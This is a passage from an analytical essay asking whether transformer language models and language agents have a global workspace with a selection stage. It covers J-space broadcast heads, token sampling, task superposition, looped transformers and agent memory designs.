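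This kind of selection helps coordination by bringing forward the content the current task needs. It isn't necessarily exclusive, since a question can make "red" more accessible without shutting out "bicycle". The image study reports similar patterns of selection across several model families and sizes, even though the models organise their workspaces differently. The study also followed one model through training. Concepts became readable early on, but the model only later became reliable at selecting the ones a question called for.

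## Whether positions and heads answer to one selection

A transformer could have a tight capacity limit at each position but not across a whole text. If one layer holds only one or two unrelated words at each position, it could still hold one or two thousand over a text of 1,000 positions. The limit at each position limits the whole system only if something coordinates selection across positions. Attention heads connect positions by copying information from earlier ones to later ones, and the sampled token connects them by becoming part of the text that every later position can access.

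### What a shared selection would predict

Suppose the word "bank" occurs at positions 100 and 600 of a text, and the riverbank and financial meanings are equally likely both times. If the model selects a meaning separately at each position, the two selections will differ in half of such texts. If it makes one selection for both positions, the meanings will almost always match. In general, if positions share a selection, admitting a content at one position makes its rivals less likely at the others.

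The two positions could also agree because a mention of boats at position 50 influenced both. A proper test would therefore force one meaning at one position and check whether the other position adopts it. Information never travels backwards through the text, so forcing the riverbank meaning at position 600 can't change anything at position 100. A forward pass can therefore have at most a one-way shared selection, in which earlier positions constrain later ones, whereas any candidate in the Blums' tournament can eliminate any other.

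If position 600 did take the same meaning as position 100, the reason might only be that the earlier meaning is evidence for the later one. Writers tend to keep using a word in the same sense, so a good predictor should carry the meaning over. A stricter test would use contents that are compatible with each other. If the presence of "violin" at position 100 made "shark" less likely at position 600, evidence about meaning would be a poor explanation, and the two positions would seem to share a limited capacity.

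An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes close to such a test. When Claude had to hold a concept and also do a calculation, the result of the calculation was less likely to appear anywhere in the sentence. A limit shared between positions would have this effect, but the longer and more complicated instructions might too. In most trials the concept and the result both still appeared, usually at different positions.

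Whether the model then held two contents at once depends on what counts as one moment. Gurnee and colleagues describe a transformer as having two time dimensions, its layers and its sequence of positions. If each position is a moment, the model switched from one content to the other, as a serial workspace would, but if the whole sentence is a moment, it held both. Hardware timing doesn't settle which reading is right, because a model computes positions one after another when it writes and in parallel when it reads a prompt, and the resulting vectors are the same. A more useful question is whether a later component can use both contents together. A head at a later position can, because it can draw on the concept from one position and the number from another in a single step.

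The lens could also mislead such a test. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, argue that it can't distinguish absent content from content that is present but idle, because it measures only how a state influences the output. If "shark" disappeared from the readout at position 600, the model might have excluded it or might still represent it without yet using it. The original lens averages over effects on later positions, which should reduce this problem. Still, a convincing test would also check the model's behaviour, for example by asking it for both words.

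### Heads that relay the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues searched for attention heads that specialise in carrying J-space contents between positions. They gave each head in the workspace layers two scores. One measures how strongly the head transmits word-directions compared with random directions. The other measures whether each word-direction stays recognisable or turns into a different one, corrected so that a head that copies everything equally well scores zero. They ranked the heads on each score, kept each head's worse rank, and called the best 1% by that rank **broadcast heads**. In the illustrative model with 80 layers of 64 heads, this would be about 28 heads.

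As a control, the researchers repeated the search with other sets of directions. One set was the same word-directions rotated together, which preserved the angles between them but meant they no longer corresponded to words. No set outside the J-space had an equally distinctive group of heads. The researchers then switched off the broadcast heads at every position and compared the effect with switching off the same number of random heads from the same layers.

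| Measure | Without broadcast heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lens's top 25 words that remained, in the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept, normally 0.54 | 0.09 | Slightly above normal |

For the last measure, the researchers added a word's direction to the model's activity and asked the model to report any concept it detected. Without the broadcast heads, the model nearly always failed, although its ordinary predictions hardly changed. This is good evidence that a small group of heads matters for making J-space contents available at other positions.

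The experiment is weaker evidence for a selection stage. About 17 of the top 25 words remained without the broadcast heads, so other heads must have carried those contents or each position must have recomputed them. He and Wu point out more generally that intervening on a candidate workspace in a large pretrained model leaves other pathways open. Copying one content also doesn't by itself exclude others. One broadcast head could copy the riverbank meaning of "bank" from one position while another copied the financial meaning from elsewhere, and the experiment didn't test whether either meaning would block the other.

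A preliminary result also suggests that the J-space helps to connect distant positions. In their commentary on the study, Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test based on trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to link two events separated by a gap. The version for Claude used sequences whose first word determines the last (if "violin" comes first, "river" always comes last), with a varying number of distractors in between. Removing the J-space contents made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. Like the broadcast-head findings, this result is about how content travels, and it doesn't show that only one content can travel at a time.

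### What later positions can still retrieve

Heads can also read material that was never selected. According to Gurnee and colleagues, attention can retrieve any representation from earlier in the text, provided an earlier layer computed it. Suppose the vector at position 100 contains both meanings of "bank" until layer 20 removes the financial one. A head in layer 15 at position 600 can read the financial meaning from position 100 and copy it to position 600, where later layers can process it further. A head in layer 40 would find only the riverbank meaning at position 100. So the financial meaning at position 100 is available to some of the model's heads but not to others.

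This makes a small workspace at each position much less restrictive. Gurnee and colleagues observe that the workspace therefore doesn't have to keep information active from one position to the next. People may have something similar, since some researchers think working memory can store an item in temporary changes to synapses and reactivate it when a cue arrives. But human working memory holds little and fades within seconds, whereas a transformer's stored states don't fade within the text it is processing.

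One position might still act as a hub if most heads attended to it. Many heads put most of their weight on a single position, known as an **attention sink**, which is often a special marker at the start of the text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tested whether sinks collect content from the whole text. In all three models, the topic of the text was no easier to identify from the sinks than by chance. The positions that did reveal the topic received very little of this attention. In two of the models, moving the starting marker to position 8 moved the sink with it. A sink might hold some other kind of content, but a sink at the first position can't collect anything from the rest of the text, because later positions can't send information to it.

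### A set, a stream or a workspace

The broadcast heads leave open how closely the accessible contents belong together. In their commentary for Eleos AI, Butlin, Long and two colleagues distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Privileged set:** some of a model's representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible control.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole, for example because the same mechanisms control which of them enter and what they affect.
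- **Global workspace:** the stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

A town's notices can illustrate the difference between a privileged set, a stream and a workspace. If people happen to read many notices in shop windows and on lampposts, those notices are a privileged set. If all the notices hang on one board, where putting up a new one may mean taking down an old one, they form a stream. If every department of the town council also checks that board and posts its own notices there, the board is something like a workspace.

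The Eleos researchers think Gurnee and colleagues provide strong evidence for a privileged set, but they aren't convinced that there is a stream. As an illustration rather than a likely account, they suggest that some representations might become accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing, through separate mechanisms that hardly influence each other. The J-lens could still find both kinds, because both would make certain words more likely.

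They acknowledge several signs of unity. The limited number of active directions suggests that contents share a space. Earlier contents also shape later ones. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down the steps, the lens showed 17, then 21, 42 and 49. But a unified stream might require each new content to depend on everything currently in it, not just on some earlier content.

The broadcast heads are the most direct evidence for shared machinery, but the Eleos researchers find them inconclusive because the scores are averages. A head could score well by relaying some parts of the J-space faithfully and ignoring others, or by relaying all of it imperfectly. If one head carried only animals and another only numbers, each kind of content would have its own channel. Heads that relayed nearly all of the J-space faithfully would be stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues say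 they haven't identified how representations enter the J-space, so nobody yet knows whether all contents enter through the same mechanism.

Another difficulty is that the lens selects directions for their influence on the output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next feedforward block amplifies word-directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Any method that searches for influential directions should find some that later parts of the model amplify, so this apparent broadcast may reflect how the directions were selected. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. It shows mathematically that the lens favours "coherent features", which are roughly directions in which a small change grows strongly through the following layers and has a consistent effect across inputs. The paper takes no position on whether these features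 belong to a workspace. Its analysis explains why the lens finds them, but not why they can also carry the intermediate steps of an argument.

The distinction matters for selection because contents in a privileged set need not compete. Many could be accessible at once, each through its own mechanism, and admitting one would not affect the rest. A stream would give contents something to compete over, but each position could have its own stream, and attention might connect these streams without merging them.

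### The token as a forced choice

Sampling does force a single choice, because the program adds only one token at each position, however the model spreads its probabilities. All layers at all later positions can then use that token. Of all the steps in a transformer, this one looks most like the final of the Blums' tournament.

The token is also extremely narrow. A vocabulary of 128,000 words or pieces of words allows at most

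$$\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits}$$

per token. A residual stream of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each stores 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as many. Not all of that storage holds useful information, but a single token could still convey only a tiny part of what the model has worked out at a position.

Later positions depend on more than the token. The model stores information from every layer at every position, and heads at new positions read it directly. If each of 80 layers stored as many numbers per position as the residual stream holds, then after 1,000 tokens the next position would have access to more than 10 billion stored bits as well as the 17 in the newest token. Many models store less to save memory, but still far more than the tokens carry.

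The store can't replace the token in carrying contents from higher layers back to lower ones. A head in layer 20 can read only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. If the model reaches a conclusion in layer 60, heads in layer 61 and above can use that conclusion at later positions, but layer 20 can receive it only as a token. The token therefore meets the passage condition for contents that go from the top of the model back to the bottom, but not for other contents.

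This return path bears on an objection to calling the J-space a workspace. Tait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, argues that it is only a working memory, because a standard transformer can't repeat the cycle of selection and broadcast within a forward pass. That is true of a single pass, but a model that writes and then rereads its own tokens does repeat the cycle. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this rereading could count as part of how the model uses its workspace. The workspace could then run for any number of steps, with a severe limit on how much passes from the top of one step to the bottom of the next.

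Written text seems to take over some of the J-space's functions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude school mathematics problems and removed the strongest J-space contents as it solved them. Its performance suffered much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

A model can choose a token without choosing an interpretation. After "The animal in the field was a", the token "horse" rules out a dog, but "large" leaves both possibilities open. The model can also go on to write that the animal was either a horse or a dog. Each position holds only one token, but several tokens together can express two incompatible possibilities and the model's uncertainty between them.

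### Keeping alternatives open

A single forward pass can work on several tasks at once. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), Zheyang Xiong and colleagues gave language models prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. For example, if half the examples translate an English word into French, the other half translate one into German, and the prompt ends with "horse", the model can give substantial probability to the beginnings of both "cheval" and "Pferd". Xiong and colleagues called this **task superposition** and found that larger models could perform more tasks in parallel. After producing its first token, however, a model tended to continue with only one of the tasks.

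Claude can represent citrus fruits and farm animals at the same token, a more recent sign that a forward pass doesn't have to select one of them. Neither case contradicts the theory of crosstalk, since the model only has to assign probabilities and never has to produce both answers. Two tasks conflict when they need the same place in the text, and sampling resolves the conflict there.

Some models can postpone choosing a token for longer by feeding the final vector back in as the next input, a method called **continuous thought**. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues analysed it in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), using the problem of whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. A model that reasons in tokens has to choose one next point at a time and may follow a dead end, whereas a continuous thought can represent all the points reached so far, and each step extends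 every route at once.

Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem this way in a number of steps equal to the network's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between pairs of points. In a network with 1,000 points and a diameter of 10, that is 10 steps. For a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in tokens, the number of steps in the best method they knew of grows with the square of the number of points. The models they trained on the problem learned to keep several routes open without explicit instruction.

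Having to choose one option and exclude the rest hurts performance on this task, much as it did for Hearsay-I. The two kinds of model differ in what they pass from one step to the next, so the forced choice comes from drawing a token. A transformer can reason over many steps without making that choice.

### Running the same layers again

Continuous thought returns a vector to the bottom of the model between positions. A **looped transformer** does something similar within each position by running the same layers several times before it predicts a token. Lower layers therefore receive what higher layers wrote in the previous loop. This answers one objection to calling the residual stream a workspace, but the positions remain as separate as before.

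Wang and Reid applied the Jacobian lens to two looped models. Ouro runs its full stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn runs a core of four layers 16 times in these experiments, with two layers before the core and two after it. For comparison, they tested Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. In both looped models, the researchers could read contents with the lens, and swapping those contents changed the answer.

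Ouro mostly reconstructs its contents in each loop, whereas we might expect a workspace to build on what it selected in the previous one. When Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another throughout the second, third and fourth loops, the answer changed to match in 38% of trials, compared with 21% when they made the swap only in the second loop. In the failed trials, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of the second loop but fell to 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. A wider intervention was harder to undo. All 42 originally correct answers survived when the researchers removed a single direction in the second loop, but only 6 survived when they removed ten.

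Huginn depends on repeated input to hold on to a selected content. An answer that appears in the second or third repetition stays readable until the last, but the model receives the original input again at every repetition. When Wang and Reid stopped supplying the input halfway through, the answer disappeared almost immediately. When they replaced the input with that of another prompt, the final output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when they did so as late as the twelfth repetition.

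Huginn behaves in nearly the opposite way to a workspace dominated by an established winner. In the model of mutually inhibiting populations, an established representation of a face could suppress that of a house receiving up to three times as much input. In Huginn, a new input displaces the old answer within about two repetitions. Quick replacement may be useful when circumstances change, but it means that Huginn keeps making new selections instead of protecting earlier ones.

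Competing concepts can also remain after one of them has started to win. Wang and Reid asked Ouro what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. "Euro" was most widespread in the J-space during the second loop and then declined by about a quarter, while "Italy" more than doubled over the loops. Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira", even though the misleading association with the euro had not disappeared.

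Looping didn't make the competition more abrupt, either. Wang and Reid repeated the test with blended words and measured how much the blend had to change for the model's response to go from 10% to 90% of the way between the two concepts. The ordinary transformer needed a change of 0.10, whereas Ouro needed 0.55, closer to the 0.8 that a purely proportional response would need. They found no such transition in the part of Huginn that the lens could read. The models also differ in size and training, and a version of Ouro with further training in reasoning needed only 0.20. But feedback alone evidently doesn't guarantee all-or-none entry, because it has to amplify a leading content, and these models' loops often restore whatever the input supports.

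### Agents that select between calls

In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider **language agents**, programs that call a language model repeatedly and store its observations, beliefs, desires and plans as text. Their main example is the agents Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Everything an agent perceives or concludes goes into a long file, the memory stream. When the agent must act, a retrieval function ranks the entries by importance, recency and relevance, and passes only the highest-ranked ones to the language model.

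The Smallville agents therefore have a bottleneck when they retrieve memories but not when they store them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that nothing has to compete for entry to the memory stream, and they doubt that the agents have separate modules that could compete. They argue that simple changes to the program would fix both problems. The modified agent would have separate modules for perception, belief and planning, whose contents would compete to enter a central workspace.

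They don't think the workspace has to be small, because attention and efficient sharing of information could work with a workspace of any size. Yet they still require contents to compete for entry through a bottleneck. The two positions are compatible if the bottleneck limits how much can enter at a time. But under such a limit, contents that lose in one cycle could enter in the next and stay beside the winner, unless the workspace also removes old contents.

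*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (Tait, Rode and Bensemann, 2026) rates ordinary transformers and several agent designs on six features of a workspace. Part of its criterion for selection is that unselected contents must not have comparable influence during the same cycle.

| Feature | Ordinary transformer | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposed agent |
|---|---|---|
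| Shared state that many parts read and write | Partial | Strong |
| Several parts contributing independently | Partial | Strong |
| Coordinated selection | Partial | Strong |
| Capacity limit | Weak | Strong |
| Contents that persist and update | Absent | Strong |
| Goals that guide selection | Absent | Strong |

These ratings describe designs more than measured behaviour. The ratings for ordinary transformers date from January 2026, six months before the J-space study, and are based mainly on the architecture. The proposed agent was rated from a description of how it would work. Tait and colleagues warn that the designers of all the agent systems they rated had set out to match global workspace theory, so the high scores don't show that useful agents naturally develop a workspace. Adding tools and memory to a deployed assistant improved some of its ratings, but none of the assistants rose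 above "weak" on capacity.

An agent program can nevertheless have a selection stage, which a forward pass can't. Suppose five modules are separate calls to a language model, and each submits a paragraph. The program picks one paragraph, includes it in the next prompt for all five, and discards the rest. If the calls share no other memory, this meets all three conditions for a selection stage: every candidate has to go through the program's choice, the losers reach no other module, and the winner reaches them all. Stored states let a transformer bypass its own tokens, but they don't let modules bypass the program's choice, because one module's call can't read the states of another's.

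Saving all five paragraphs in a shared log that any module could search would undo this, because a losing paragraph could return at any time, as it can from the memory stream in Smallville. A limit on prompt length wouldn't be enough either. Tait and colleagues exclude such accidental limits, including keeping whatever arrived last, unless the system has a policy for deciding what to admit.

The reviewed designs differ in how strictly they select what to broadcast. CogniPair broadcasts only the most salient module's content in each cycle, while MAGUS keeps a fixed number of the best candidates. Because ordinary code sets the number, a programmer could raise it from one to a hundred without changing the modules or how they communicate. Doing so would directly test how much a capacity limit contributes to coordination.
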